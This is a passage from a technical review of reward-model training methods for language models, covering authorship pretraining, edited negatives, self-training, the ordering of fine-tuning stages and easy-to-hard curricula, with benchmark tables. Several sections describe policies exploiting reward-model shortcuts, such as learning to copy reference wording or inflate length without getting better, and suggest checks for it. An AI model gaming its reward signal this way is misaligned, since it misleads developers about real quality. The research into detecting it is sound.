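Learning to tell 184 policies apart could teach a scorer more of the subtle features of text than 150,000 human rankings would. But policies also differ in length, formatting and favourite phrases, so the scorer could often identify the policy without using the answer's content. Some policies tended to repeat themselves, and Dou and colleagues deliberately left some of this repetition in when they cleaned the data.

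After pretraining alone, the 1.8-billion-parameter scorer picked the response people preferred 66.3% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 74.0%. Recognising authors therefore provides some information about quality, but the embedding model did about as well as the scorer did before fine-tuning, at 65.5%.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". The fine-tuned scorer gives 0.7 to an exact copy of the correct reference, −6.5 to a correct answer that counts the letters one by one, and −9.5 to a wrong answer in almost the same words as the reference. The scorer weights correctness more heavily than similar wording here, but it also penalises a correct answer heavily for differing from the reference.

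In the other example, the prompt asks for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. An original summary scores only 0.8 higher than a factually incorrect near-copy of the reference, which implies a preference probability of 69%. An exact copy of the reference scores 7.4 higher than the original summary. Training a policy on these scores would strongly push it towards the reference's wording, even if its own answer was already good.

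Like the length weight in the two-feature example, an authorship shortcut can survive fine-tuning unless the rankings include counterexamples, such as a poor response from the model that wrote the reference ranked below a better one from another model. In the paper's method section, a single policy writes all three responses in each example, which would rule out counterexamples. According to the dataset description, however, two of the responses for most prompts came from existing datasets and one from a leading model. These examples could weaken or strengthen the shortcut, depending on how often the model that wrote the reference also wrote the worst response.

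The clearest evidence that authorship can be a misleading training signal for reward models comes from image captions. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The scorer got 36% of comparisons right on a general benchmark, well below chance. In every best-of-n test, it also chose captions that mentioned more objects that weren't in the image.

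In the caption experiment, one kind of author was always right. POLAR avoids this problem in pretraining because any policy can write the reference. Developers who build comparisons by always preferring a strong model's response to a weak model's have more reason to worry about it, because their data is much closer to that of the caption experiment.

### Making the worse response

Li and colleagues avoid the authorship problem by editing the preferred caption to make the rejected one. For example, they might change "red fence" to "blue fence" and keep every other word the same. The two captions then have the same author and style, and usually almost the same length.

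The researchers trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen vision-language model, which reads images and text. The linear layer takes its input from an intermediate layer of the model, which worked better than using the last layer. The researchers used labelled data only to choose this intermediate layer. With a 32-billion-parameter base model, the method scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a test of image-related responses, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. With 15,000 comparisons of each kind, training the linear layer on edited captions worked better than training it on curated preferences, but curated preferences worked about as well when the researchers trained the whole network.

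The edits controlled length imperfectly because some of them shortened the caption. The same training recipe produced opposite length biases in the two models. On a set of safety comparisons where length alone identifies the correct answer, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%.

The choice of edits also affected what the scorer learned. Li and colleagues trained two scorers on separate parts of the same collection, divided by how easily another model could detect the edit. The scorers were almost equally accurate on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%) but scored 72.0% and 78.4% on detecting hallucinations. The order of the examples mattered much less. Sorting them by difficulty in either direction changed accuracy on the main benchmark by at most 1.4 points, which is consistent with the earlier argument about frozen base models.

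They also tested edited captions as a first stage. The second stage used 2,400 pairs of a policy's own responses, which an automatic checker had marked as right or wrong.

| Training data (4-billion-parameter model) | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Edited captions only | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| Checked responses only | 61.6 | 70.5 |
| Edited captions, then checked responses | 69.0 | 72.3 |

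The first stage clearly helped compared with using the checked responses alone. The second stage added little on these benchmarks, and with one seed per result, the extra point on VL-RewardBench could be noise. No run mixed the captions with the checked responses, so the table can't show whether the captions had to come first.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea for text in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They split web pages about mathematics into passages and cut each passage in two. The reward model learns to score the true continuation above continuations of other passages in the same batch. After at most 11 million tokens, the best checkpoint scored up to 7.7 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the same model with an untrained scoring layer. An untrained scoring layer is a low baseline, and choosing the best checkpoint by its benchmark score makes the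 gain look larger.

The gain depended heavily on how hard the wrong continuations were to reject. Cutting passages in mid-sentence gave the 7.7-point gain, while cutting only between sentences gave 0.8. Fan and colleagues explain that the mid-sentence method kept more neighbouring passages from the same page in a batch, so the model couldn't reject wrong continuations just because they were off topic. They also added a penalty on large scores to prevent overconfident margins. The penalty raised the gain in best-of-n accuracy from 2.8 to 5.4 points.

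### Letting the reward model label its own data

*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled responses differently. It first trains a separate model to explain why one response is better than another, using 40,500 comparisons with written explanations. This model then writes explanations for a million labelled comparisons, from which the reward model learns to reason before giving a verdict.

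Three rounds of self-training followed. In each round, the reward model chose the better response in each pair from a new batch of 500,000 unlabelled StackExchange pairs, and the separate model explained the choices. Repeated votes and a confidence threshold removed doubtful labels. The reward model then trained on the new examples and the earlier ones. After the last round, the researchers fine-tuned the reward model on the 40,500 comparisons with human explanations.

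The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench, another test of reward models. A generative model trained on the same labelled comparisons, without the explanations or self-training, scored 79.2% and 76.9%. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the unlabelled pairs. Accuracy rose most over the first 1.5 million examples, which include both labelled and unlabelled data.

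*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* had used a similar loop in 2024, also with a confidence threshold. A threshold removes uncertain labels but can keep confident mistakes. A reward model that relies on length will be most confident when one response is much longer, so self-training could reinforce the shortcut. Wang and colleagues found no sign of overoptimisation in GRAM-R² when it chose among more and more answers, including on a coding test where another reward model's choices got worse. They didn't test specifically for inherited shortcuts.

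Some methods use no labels at any stage. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score each step of a solution without human labels or checked final answers. Reinforcement learning was more robust with this model as the reward than with a counterpart trained on correct labels. This suggests that labels aren't always necessary for robustness, at least for step-by-step reasoning.

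### Choosing and checking a label-free stage

For most developers, GRAM's first stage is the easier one to try because it needs only prompts with two responses each. Most of its benefit came from the first 200,000 pairs. Responses to the developer's own prompts are the best choice. A useful pilot would compare this stage with equally long training on single example answers, and with a run that trains on both GRAM losses at once. If single answers work as well, the developer doesn't need to collect pairs.

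POLAR's approach makes sense only when a good reference response is available for every prompt. A developer should first fine-tune an ordinary base model to use references, because this gave most of the accuracy gain with a tiny fraction of the compute. Authorship pretraining showed little benefit on fixed comparisons, so a reinforcement learning run is needed to show whether it is worth adding.

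To check for an authorship shortcut, a developer can rewrite correct answers in several styles and put errors into close copies of the reference. If the flawed copies score higher than the correct rewrites, the scorer is relying too much on similarity. During reinforcement learning, the developer can also track how much the policy's wording overlaps with the references. If the overlap and the reward both rise but an independent judge's scores do not, the policy is probably learning to imitate the references without getting better at the task.

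## Ordering labelled datasets across fine-tuning stages

A developer may have several labelled datasets, such as a large public collection with unreliable labels, a few thousand expert judgements, a safety set and a set of coding questions. The reward model can train on them one after another or mixed together. Most published recipes put the large, noisy data first and the careful data last. No published experiment seems to have compared that order with the reverse order and with mixing, using the same labelled datasets to train a reward model, so the evidence for the usual order is weaker. Some developers have reported accuracy by domain before and after a final stage, which shows what earlier learning such a stage can overwrite.

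### Noisy data first, careful data last

*Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes a typical recipe. Cohere trained its reward model for one pass on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, relabelled by an ensemble of reward models, and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. It chose two stages because its reward models memorised their data, and their performance collapsed on a second pass. A single pass over both datasets mixed together would also avoid repetition, so memorisation does not by itself justify separate stages.

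Cohere cut the peak learning rate from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the second stage, which should protect what the model learned earlier. But it also cut the batch size from 1,024 to 16, so the second stage's 350,000 comparisons produced five to six times as many updates as the first stage's 4 million. Because the size of an Adam update depends mainly on the learning rate, the second stage could move the weights roughly 40% as far as the first, with only 9% as much data.

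The labels in the last stage also affect calibration. Cohere set the target probability to 0.999 for its most trusted comparisons, which corresponds to a reward margin of 6.9, and to 0.5 for ties. People rarely agree 99.9% of the time, so the 0.999 target could make the model overconfident on ordinary comparisons without harming its rankings. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which trains a reward model for music, instead uses label smoothing to limit overconfidence during the noisy stage, which runs for 2,000 steps on machine-made labels. It then fine-tunes the model on 6,647 human-annotated examples.

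The reward model in the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) also trains on public datasets before its developers' own human annotations. To choose the public datasets, the developers trained a separate reward model on each one and kept the datasets whose models did well on internal benchmarks. This test takes little compute, but it can reject a narrow dataset that would be valuable when combined with others.

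### What a second stage changes

The Generalizable Reward Model offers the clearest view of a second stage, because its developers released models from before and after it. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained the first stage on a public mixture of about 700,000 comparisons. They then fine-tuned the model on a much smaller dataset from the company Skywork, whose later version has about 80,000 comparisons. The Hugging Face model cards *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft* and *GRM Gemma 2B rewardmodel ft* give RewardBench accuracy before and after the Skywork stage for models of several sizes.

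| Base model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6 → 95.5 | 67.8 → 86.2 | 89.2 → 90.8 | 92.3 → 93.6 | 87.0 → 91.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4 → 91.6 | 67.1 → 84.9 | 88.2 → 92.7 | 91.6 → 94.6 | 85.8 → 90.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 97.2 → 93.0 | 59.6 → 77.2 | 86.9 → 92.2 | 80.3 → 91.2 | 81.0 → 88.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 95.5 → 89.4 | 48.7 → 75.2 | 80.0 → 85.5 | 76.8 → 88.8 | 75.3 → 84.7 |

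The average rose by 4.5 to 9.4 points, which hid a drop in accuracy on ordinary chat in all four models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the drop was 11 more mistakes in 358 comparisons, which could be chance in a single run. A drop in all four models is harder to attribute to chance.

This pattern could be forgetting, or the second stage could have weakened a shortcut. Chat Hard includes trick comparisons in which the worse response looks better. A model that relies less on polish would gain there and lose some easy chat comparisons, where the polished response is usually better. To distinguish the two explanations, a developer could read the comparisons that the model gets wrong only after the second stage and check whether the preferred responses are mostly longer or more heavily formatted.

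The table also can't show whether the first stage was necessary. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a RewardBench score of 93.1 for an earlier Skywork model, higher than the two-stage model's 91.5. That earlier model was built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the 80,000 comparisons without the large mixture. The base models differ, so the gap doesn't prove that the large stage was useless, but training the two-stage model's base on the 80,000 comparisons alone would have been an easy control.

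Later stages do not always have this much effect. According to its model card on Hugging Face, the reward model URM starts from another Skywork model, then learns to predict ratings of separate qualities, and finally learns from preference comparisons how to weight those ratings. In the benchmark results that Liu and colleagues collected, URM scored 73.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 73.1 for the Skywork model it started from. Its scores rose by 2.5 points on precise instruction following and fell by 1.5 on safety and 1.1 on factuality.

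*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) trained a reward model on helpfulness ratings and then on preference comparisons. The model scored 93.7 on RewardBench, while the best models trained with only one of these objectives scored 92.7 and 93.0. The gain probably comes from combining the two kinds of label, since they contain different information. Training on both at once might have worked equally well.

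### Sequence or mixture

Driss and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They found that learning weights for a noisy pool beat training on the target comparisons, but they describe this baseline inconsistently. In one place they describe it as training on the pool and then on the target comparisons. In another, they include the target comparisons in ordinary training alongside the pool, which would make the baseline a mixture. The result therefore can't count for or against either training in sequence or mixing the data.

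Their linear example, in which a small clean stage can't fully repair a flawed first one, is more informative because it shows how much of the error survives. If a feature has the wrong weight after the first stage and is uncorrelated with the other main feature in the target data, fine-tuning to convergence leaves this fraction of the error:

λ / (λ + v)

Here v is the sum of the feature's squared values over the target examples, and λ is the total variance of many weak, irrelevant features, which the model can use to fit the target examples without correcting the faulty weight. If λ is 10 and the feature has size 1 in each of 30 target examples, then v is 30 and a quarter of the error remains. If the feature never varies in the target data, v is zero and all of the error remains.

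Driss and colleagues also prove that, even with correct labels, training on the large dataset and then on the target set can leave an error if the two emphasise different features. This error can remain however large the first dataset grows. Choosing the best subset of the large dataset removes this error too.

### Keeping what earlier stages taught

The most direct protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes earlier data into each later stage. *COPR* (2023) stores 1% of the data from each earlier preference task and adds it to new ones. In the Generalizable Reward Model's recipe, 1% of the first stage would be 7,000 comparisons, or about 8% of an 87,000-comparison second stage. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), replaying a model's earlier successful answers gave higher final training rewards in all six mathematics and coding settings. Both papers train policies,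 so they are only indirect evidence that replay would help a reward model.

Replaying earlier data works less well when the datasets disagree. Suppose judges choose the more cautious response in 90% of safety comparisons but only 30% of chat comparisons, and the reward model has one weight for caution. If each cautious response is one unit more cautious than its rival, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model's probability of preferring the cautious response equals the share of cautious choices in the training data. A final stage on chat alone takes that probability to 30%. Making safety data 10% of the stage raises it to 36%, and an equal mix gives 60%, which is too low for safety and too high for chat.

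To judge both safety and chat comparisons correctly, the model has to learn that whether caution is better depends on the prompt. Training on both in the same stage encourages this. In the experiment with two answer formats in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, marking the format in the input removed the effect of order, which supports this idea. If different teams labelled the datasets under different guidelines, adding the relevant guideline to the prompt would be worth trying before tuning the proportions of the datasets.

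Freezing the network and training only a scoring head preserves the earlier features, but it works well only if they already suit the task. When Yang and colleagues froze Gemma 2B before any preference training, it got 63.8% of held-out comparisons right, compared with 72.1% for full training, and training the head on ten times as much data did not help. Freezing worked much better after a first stage of preference training. According to a model card on Hugging Face, a new linear layer on the frozen 8-billion-parameter Generalizable Reward Model scored 86.1 on RewardBench, close to the original model's 87.0.

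The same method can help diagnose forgetting. If accuracy falls in one domain, a developer can freeze the network and train a new linear layer on a mixture of old and new comparisons. If accuracy recovers, the useful features are still there and only the final weighting changed. If it doesn't, the later stage has probably damaged the features themselves.

A regulariser lets the network change, but less freely. The Generalizable Reward Model keeps the base model's text-prediction layer beside the new scoring layer and trains both with the loss

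L = (1 − α)L_preference + αL_text

The text loss keeps the network able to generate the preferred responses. It raised a Gemma 2B reward model's accuracy on HHH-Alignment, an out-of-distribution test, from 73.4% to 79.8% with 400,000 comparisons and from 70.3% to 78.7% with 40,000. It therefore helped slightly more with less preference data.

The text loss also made the reward model more robust. Yang and colleagues labelled 20,000 comparisons with a gold reward model, trained reward models on them, and used these for best-of-n sampling. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the responses chosen by the regularised model had an average gold score of 1.5, against 0.5 for the ordinary one. In reinforcement learning, gold scores began to fall early with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the regularised one. These tests cover a single preference stage, so they show the value of preserving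 what the base model learned in pretraining, which may include value preferences, but not that the text loss preserves what a reward model learned from one preference dataset when it is trained on the next.

Other methods constrain the updates more directly. *HPSv3++* (2026) uses orthogonal gradient descent to adapt an image reward model to images from newer generators. This method removes the part of each update that would most change the model's outputs on earlier examples. *FLoRA* (2025) adapts robotics reward functions with small low-rank matrices. Such constraints can also preserve earlier mistakes, so they are a poor choice when the new data are meant to correct the old.

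### Staged curation

*Skywork-Reward-V2* has a two-stage pipeline, but the stages are for selecting data. People first checked a small set of comparisons under a strict protocol. The developers then trained a reward model and tested it against these human labels. For each comparison it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar ones from an unverified pool. For each one it got right, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, where p was the model's confidence, so a confidence of 70% meant three. Language models were shown similar human-labelled examples and labelled the retrieved comparisons.

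Eight rounds of this produced about a million comparisons. The developers then filtered tens of millions more automatically, based on agreement with the current reward model, with a model trained only on human-verified data, and with language-model judges. This left 26 million of 40 million comparisons.

Each reward model in the curation curves trained on all the comparisons accumulated up to its round. The final models trained for one pass on all 26 million comparisons, with a constant learning rate. Liu and colleagues did not plan an order for the comparisons within that pass, so the results are evidence about data quality, not training order. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) similarly merges newly cleaned data with its earlier set before training an improved reward model for images and text, then uses that model to clean the merged set again.

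The ablations suggest that careful labelling matters a lot. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across benchmarks and added comparisons that people had labelled in three ways.

| What the human labellers could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| No added comparisons | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
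| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 |

In a separate ablation, filtering with language models alone added only 0.1 points. Training on 12 million extra uncurated comparisons did not improve on the starting model. The final run outperformed the best earlier open model, a 70-billion-parameter one, after about 290,000 comparisons from an early 16-million version of the curated set.

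Curation also seems to have made the reward model rely less on style. On the RM-Bench comparisons where style favours the wrong answer, the new Llama 3.1 8B model scored 86.5%, compared with 49.3% for Skywork's earlier model from the same base. Training one model on the final comparisons in the order the pipeline collected them, and another on the same comparisons shuffled, could test whether order also matters.

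### Reward models that reason before judging

Reward models that write out their reasoning usually train in two stages. They first learn to imitate written judgements, and then reinforcement learning rewards them for choosing the correct response. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this schedule on Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

For the imitation stage, stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 8,700 judgements explaining known preferences. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward model then trained on a larger set of chat, mathematics and coding comparisons, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. It is instructed to solve a reasoning problem before judging the answers, and to write weighted criteria before judging a chat response. A KL penalty keeps it close to the model it was at the start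 of reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues removed or replaced stages in the 32-billion-parameter version. RMB is another reward model benchmark.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Written judgements | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Written judgements, then verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Written judgements, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

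The third row shows a later stage undoing an earlier one. Training on bare verdicts raised the RewardBench score by 2.2 points but cut the RMB score by 6.6, to about the level of a model never trained on written judgements. The model had probably stopped using its reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved all three scores because it rewards correct verdicts while still letting the model reason first.

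Removing the imitation stage did less harm, at least on RewardBench. With the same instructions, reinforcement learning alone scored 90.8, against 91.4 for the full schedule. Imitation raised the chat score by 3.0 points but lowered the reasoning score by 1.1. It also made training more stable. In a 14-billion-parameter run without it, the reward dropped sharply near the end.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM from Gemma 2 27B. The model writes principles for judging a prompt, critiques each response and scores it from 1 to 10. In the imitation stage, it trained on judgements sampled from language models not yet trained for this task. The researchers discarded judgements that reached the wrong verdict and questions the model always got right. For some questions they put the correct answer in the prompt, but the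 resulting judgements sometimes contained reasoning shortcuts. This was one reason they added reinforcement learning.

Their ablation varied both stages, and the table gives average scores across benchmarks.

| | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation of judgements | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Imitation of judgements | 68.8 | 69.9 |

Either stage alone provided about 70% of the combined gain, so their effects partly overlap. The first stage also included general instruction data, and a version without it scored only 63.3. This data may work like replay, preserving the model's ability to follow instructions while it learns to judge.

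Reinforcement learning helped more when the model judged each case several times. With one sampled judgement, the full model scored 67.9 and the imitation-only model 67.8. When Liu and colleagues summed the scores from eight judgements, the full model reached 70.6 and the imitation-only model 69.3. A developer who uses a single sampled judgement may therefore gain little from the reinforcement learning stage.

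Skipping imitation does not always work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports switching to a model that had already learned to reason after reinforcement learning similar to DeepSeek-GRM's was unsuccessful from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Model size may also affect this choice. RM-R1 versions that started from models trained on 800,000 general reasoning examples averaged 4.7 points lower than the standard versions at 7 billion parameters, but 1.8 points higher at 14 billion and 0.3 higher at 32 billion.

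None of these ablations puts reinforcement learning before imitation or trains on both objectives together. The GRAM-R² recipe from Wang and colleagues ends with imitation of human explanations, but without a run in the opposite order, its scores can't show whether the explanations belonged at the end.

Imitation is the less demanding stage to try first, since RM-R1 needed fewer than 9,000 written judgements for it. A developer who adds reinforcement learning should save checkpoints throughout and test several by training a policy with each. Results from Raychev and colleagues suggest that the most accurate checkpoint may not be the best one to use.

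## Ordering comparisons from easy to hard

A developer can also reorder the comparisons within a single dataset, so that the reward model starts with pairs where one response is clearly better and finishes with pairs where the two are close in quality. Most published tests of this order report an improvement. But the direct evidence for reward models comes mainly from one study, and several of the curricula also give hard comparisons less weight in training. The lower weight could produce much of the improvement even if the order had no effect.

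### Measuring difficulty

Developers use four main measures of how hard a comparison is. Each can mistake something else for difficulty.

| Measure | Where it comes from | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator confidence | Labellers rate how sure they are | Vague guidelines, or a labeller without the right expertise |
| Outside score gap | Another model scores both responses | That model's blind spots and shortcuts |
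| The learner's own margin | The model in training scores both responses | A wrong label |
| How the pair was built | One prompt asks for a good response, another for a bad one | A model that ignored the prompt, which puts a wrong label among the "easy" pairs |

Difficulty and label noise are hard to separate because close comparisons are inherently noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a randomly chosen judge picks the less popular response 12% of the time if the true margin is 2, and 40% of the time if it is 0.4. Sorting comparisons from largest to smallest true margin therefore also sorts them from cleaner to noisier labels, even if no labeller is careless.

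*Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers had rated their confidence from 1 to 9. When the labellers were less sure, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with their choices less often, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model tended to show a smaller gap between its scores for the two summaries. The score gap from an outside reward model is therefore a reasonable substitute for human confidence on average, though it can be wrong about individual pairs.

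When comparisons are ordered by the learner's own margin, the sign of the margin matters. Suppose a reward model scores a correct answer 3 points above a wrong one, but the label is reversed. The signed margin is −3, which puts the pair among the hardest. Lin and colleagues sorted by the absolute gap of 3, so the same mislabelled pair would be among the easiest.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that a comparison's difficulty is fairly stable across models and training subsets. They recorded the training step after which a model reliably ranked each of 300 held-out comparisons correctly. Four models, each trained on ten different subsets of the data, learned the comparisons in a similar order. Checking every comparison after every step takes a lot of compute, so they also tried a measure that needs less. They trained models on half of the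 data, computed the loss on the other half, and averaged over three random splits. The two measures correlated at about 0.93.

They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of comparisons to test whether these were mislabelled. Performance did not recover, and they concluded that label noise is not the main cause of difficulty. But the test only rules out a very high error rate, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong.

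### Curriculum-RLAIF

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model labels the comparisons instead of people. Lin and colleagues avoid having to measure difficulty by building pairs that should be easy or hard. They have the base model respond to a prompt in the ordinary way, or with added instructions to respond well or badly. The reward model then trains in four stages, each using a quarter of the prompts:

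1. Contrastive pairs: a deliberately good response against a deliberately bad one.
2. Bridging pairs: an ordinary response against a deliberately bad one.
3. Bridging pairs: a deliberately good response against an ordinary one.
4. Random pairs: two ordinary responses, with Llama 3.3 70B choosing the better one.

The experiments covered three tasks (harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation) and three base models (Gemma 2B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B). Each reward model was used to train a policy with reinforcement learning, and GPT-4o judged how often the policy's response beat the base model's on 1,000 prompts. Every method used the same total number of comparisons. The last column of the table averages the results over the nine combinations of task and base model.

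| Comparisons and order | Llama 3 8B, harmlessness | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, conventional training | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Random pairs, sorted by the learner's margin | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Random pairs, sorted by an outside scorer | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Contrastive pairs only | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Four stages, easy to hard | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Four stages, shuffled | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Four stages, reversed | 0.80 | 0.83 |
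| All four kinds, sorted by the learner's margin | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The four-stage curriculum beat conventional training by 4 to 9 points in all nine combinations. Its reward models were also more accurate. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on human-labelled comparisons rose from 71% to 77% for harmlessness and from 82% to 89% for summaries. The gain was largest on comparisons where labellers had been unsure. Lin and colleagues did not report accuracy for the shuffled or reversed stages, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the order.

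### How much of the gain comes from order

Lin and colleagues conclude from the shuffled and reversed runs that the order of difficulty matters. But the shuffled runs reorder whole stages rather than individual examples, so the reward model still trains on one kind of pair at a time, and the last kind can have a disproportionate influence. None of their runs, including those in the appendices, mixes all four kinds of pair throughout training. The closest run moves gradually from contrastive pairs to random pairs, but it leaves out the bridging pairs and is itself a curriculum. Its average win rate was 0.88.

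The stages also differ in ways other than difficulty. Random pairs contain ordinary responses, which are the most similar to what the policy will write when reinforcement learning begins, and they are the only pairs that the 70-billion-parameter judge labelled. The easy-to-hard order ends with these pairs, while the reversed order ends with exaggerated good and bad responses. The reversed run may have done badly because of its last stage, regardless of how difficult the earlier stages were. A useful test would be to train on the first three kinds of pair shuffled together, then on the random pairs. If this worked as well as the full curriculum, the gradual increase in difficulty would be unnecessary.

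The early stages also contained some wrong labels. GPT-4o judged the supposedly better response to be worse in 11% to 15% of the bridging pairs written by Gemma 2B, 4% to 9% of those by Llama 3 8B, and 1% to 3% of those by Qwen2.5 32B. A small base model may therefore produce an "easy" stage with many wrong labels.

The closest test of order alone uses only random pairs. Before each stage, the reward model scores the remaining comparisons and trains next on those with the largest score gaps, taking a quarter of the dataset each time. On harmlessness, this raised the win rate from 0.83 to 0.90 for the model with 2 billion parameters, from 0.88 to 0.89 for the one with 8 billion, and from 0.91 to 0.93 for the one with 32 billion. It helped in all nine combinations, by 2.9 points on average. Sorting similar data with an outside 70-billion-parameter scorer added only 1.1 points on average and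 did worse than conventional training in four of the nine.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. If the spreads Lin and colleagues report are standard deviations, the formula from *The Free-Recipe Limit* implies that confirming the one-point gain for Llama 3 8B would take about 100 runs of each order, and they did five. The 7-point gain for Gemma 2B is much harder to attribute to chance.

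The table also suggests that order and data each contributed about half of the gain. Sorting the random pairs by the learner's margin raised the average win rate from 0.87 to 0.90, and applying the same sorting to all four kinds of pair raised it to 0.93. But results for the missing unsorted mixture could change this estimate, because the new pairs might have provided most of the gain without sorting.

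A policy's win rate is also only an indirect measure of the reward model's robustness, because it shows that the reward model was still useful after one amount of reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues did not track a gold score as optimisation increased, so a curriculum could have improved the policy without delaying overoptimisation. Many of the win rates against the base model were above 90%, which leaves little room to tell good policies apart.

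### Curricula in direct preference optimisation

Most of the other evidence comes from DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, using the same implied reward that served to compare Gemma and Llama. If y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one, putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

−log sigmoid(β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

In DPO, the policy π is its own reward model. Its reward for a response is β times the log ratio of the response's probability under π to its probability under the reference model. DPO experiments therefore provide evidence about how a model learns from ordered comparisons. They provide less evidence about robustness, because no second model is optimized against the reward model, which could expose responses that the reward model overrates.

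Many DPO curricula also replace the reference model π₀ with the current policy at the start of each stage. Every margin then returns to zero, so even comparisons the model had already learned produce large gradients again, and the policy can move further from where it began. A gain from such a curriculum may therefore come from updating the reference instead of from the order of the comparisons.

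In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) sorted about 64,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback by two measures. The first is the gap between the scores GPT-4 gives the two responses. The second is prompt complexity. To measure it, they sampled ten responses to each prompt from a model, measured how predictable each response was to a fixed language model, and took the standard deviation. They also ran a control that most other studies lack, with the same training stages and reference updates but with comparisons assigned to stages at random. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of 10, and on AlpacaEval 2.

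| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 8.15 | 28.6% |
| Random stages | 8.08 | 27.8% |
| Sorted by prompt complexity | 8.12 | 29.3% |
| Sorted by score gap | 8.28 | 32.1% |
| Sorted by both | 8.48 | 35.1% |

The standard deviation on MT-Bench was about 0.05 over five seeds, so the gains from sorting by score gap and by both measures were much larger than the variation between seeds. Random stages did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, so staging alone can't explain the gains. Sorting by prompt complexity alone had almost no effect. In blind comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on comparisons sorted by both measures to ordinary DPO in 58% of cases and preferred ordinary DPO in 27%. The pattern also held with a 70-billion-parameter model, although that test had no random-stage control.

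The study did not test hard-to-easy order, and its learning-rate schedule could also explain the gain. The rate rises over the first 10% of steps and then falls to zero along a cosine curve. If one schedule covers the whole run, the last third of training accounts for only about 7% of the learning rate summed over all steps. Sorting puts the hardest comparisons there, so they barely affect the model. In the control, easy and hard comparisons are equally likely to come last. The gain may therefore come from giving hard comparisons less weight rather than from learning the easy ones first.

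Li and colleagues argue that sorting makes gradients less noisy. Each DPO gradient is a direction multiplied by the usual Bradley-Terry weight of 1 − P. They expect complex prompts to make the directions vary more and unclear preferences to make the weights vary more. But at the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every weight is one half, however clear the preference is, and the argument doesn't justify putting pairs with large score gaps at the very beginning.

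They also reversed 20% of the labels at random. This lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.47 points for ordinary DPO and by 0.30 for the curriculum sorted by both measures. They credit the curriculum with filtering out noise, but their score gap doesn't depend on which response is labeled as preferred. Reversing a label therefore doesn't change a comparison's place in the order, so the reversed labels would be about equally common in every stage.

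### Safety training with an order-only test

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, separate order from the other parts of a curriculum. They took three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training had been removed and trained them with DPO on about 7,400 comparisons between a safe and an unsafe response. To measure difficulty, they had the starting model answer each prompt, and counted a comparison as easier if the answer was closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one.

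They then tested the models on three sets of harmful requests from other sources. The table shows the share of harmful responses, averaged over the three models and three test sets.

| Training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, shuffled | 23.5% |
| Easy to hard, one stage, fixed reference | 19.3% |
| Three difficulty stages, shuffled within each, new reference each time | 19.1% |
| Sampling from a growing pool, easiest first, fixed reference | 13.9% |
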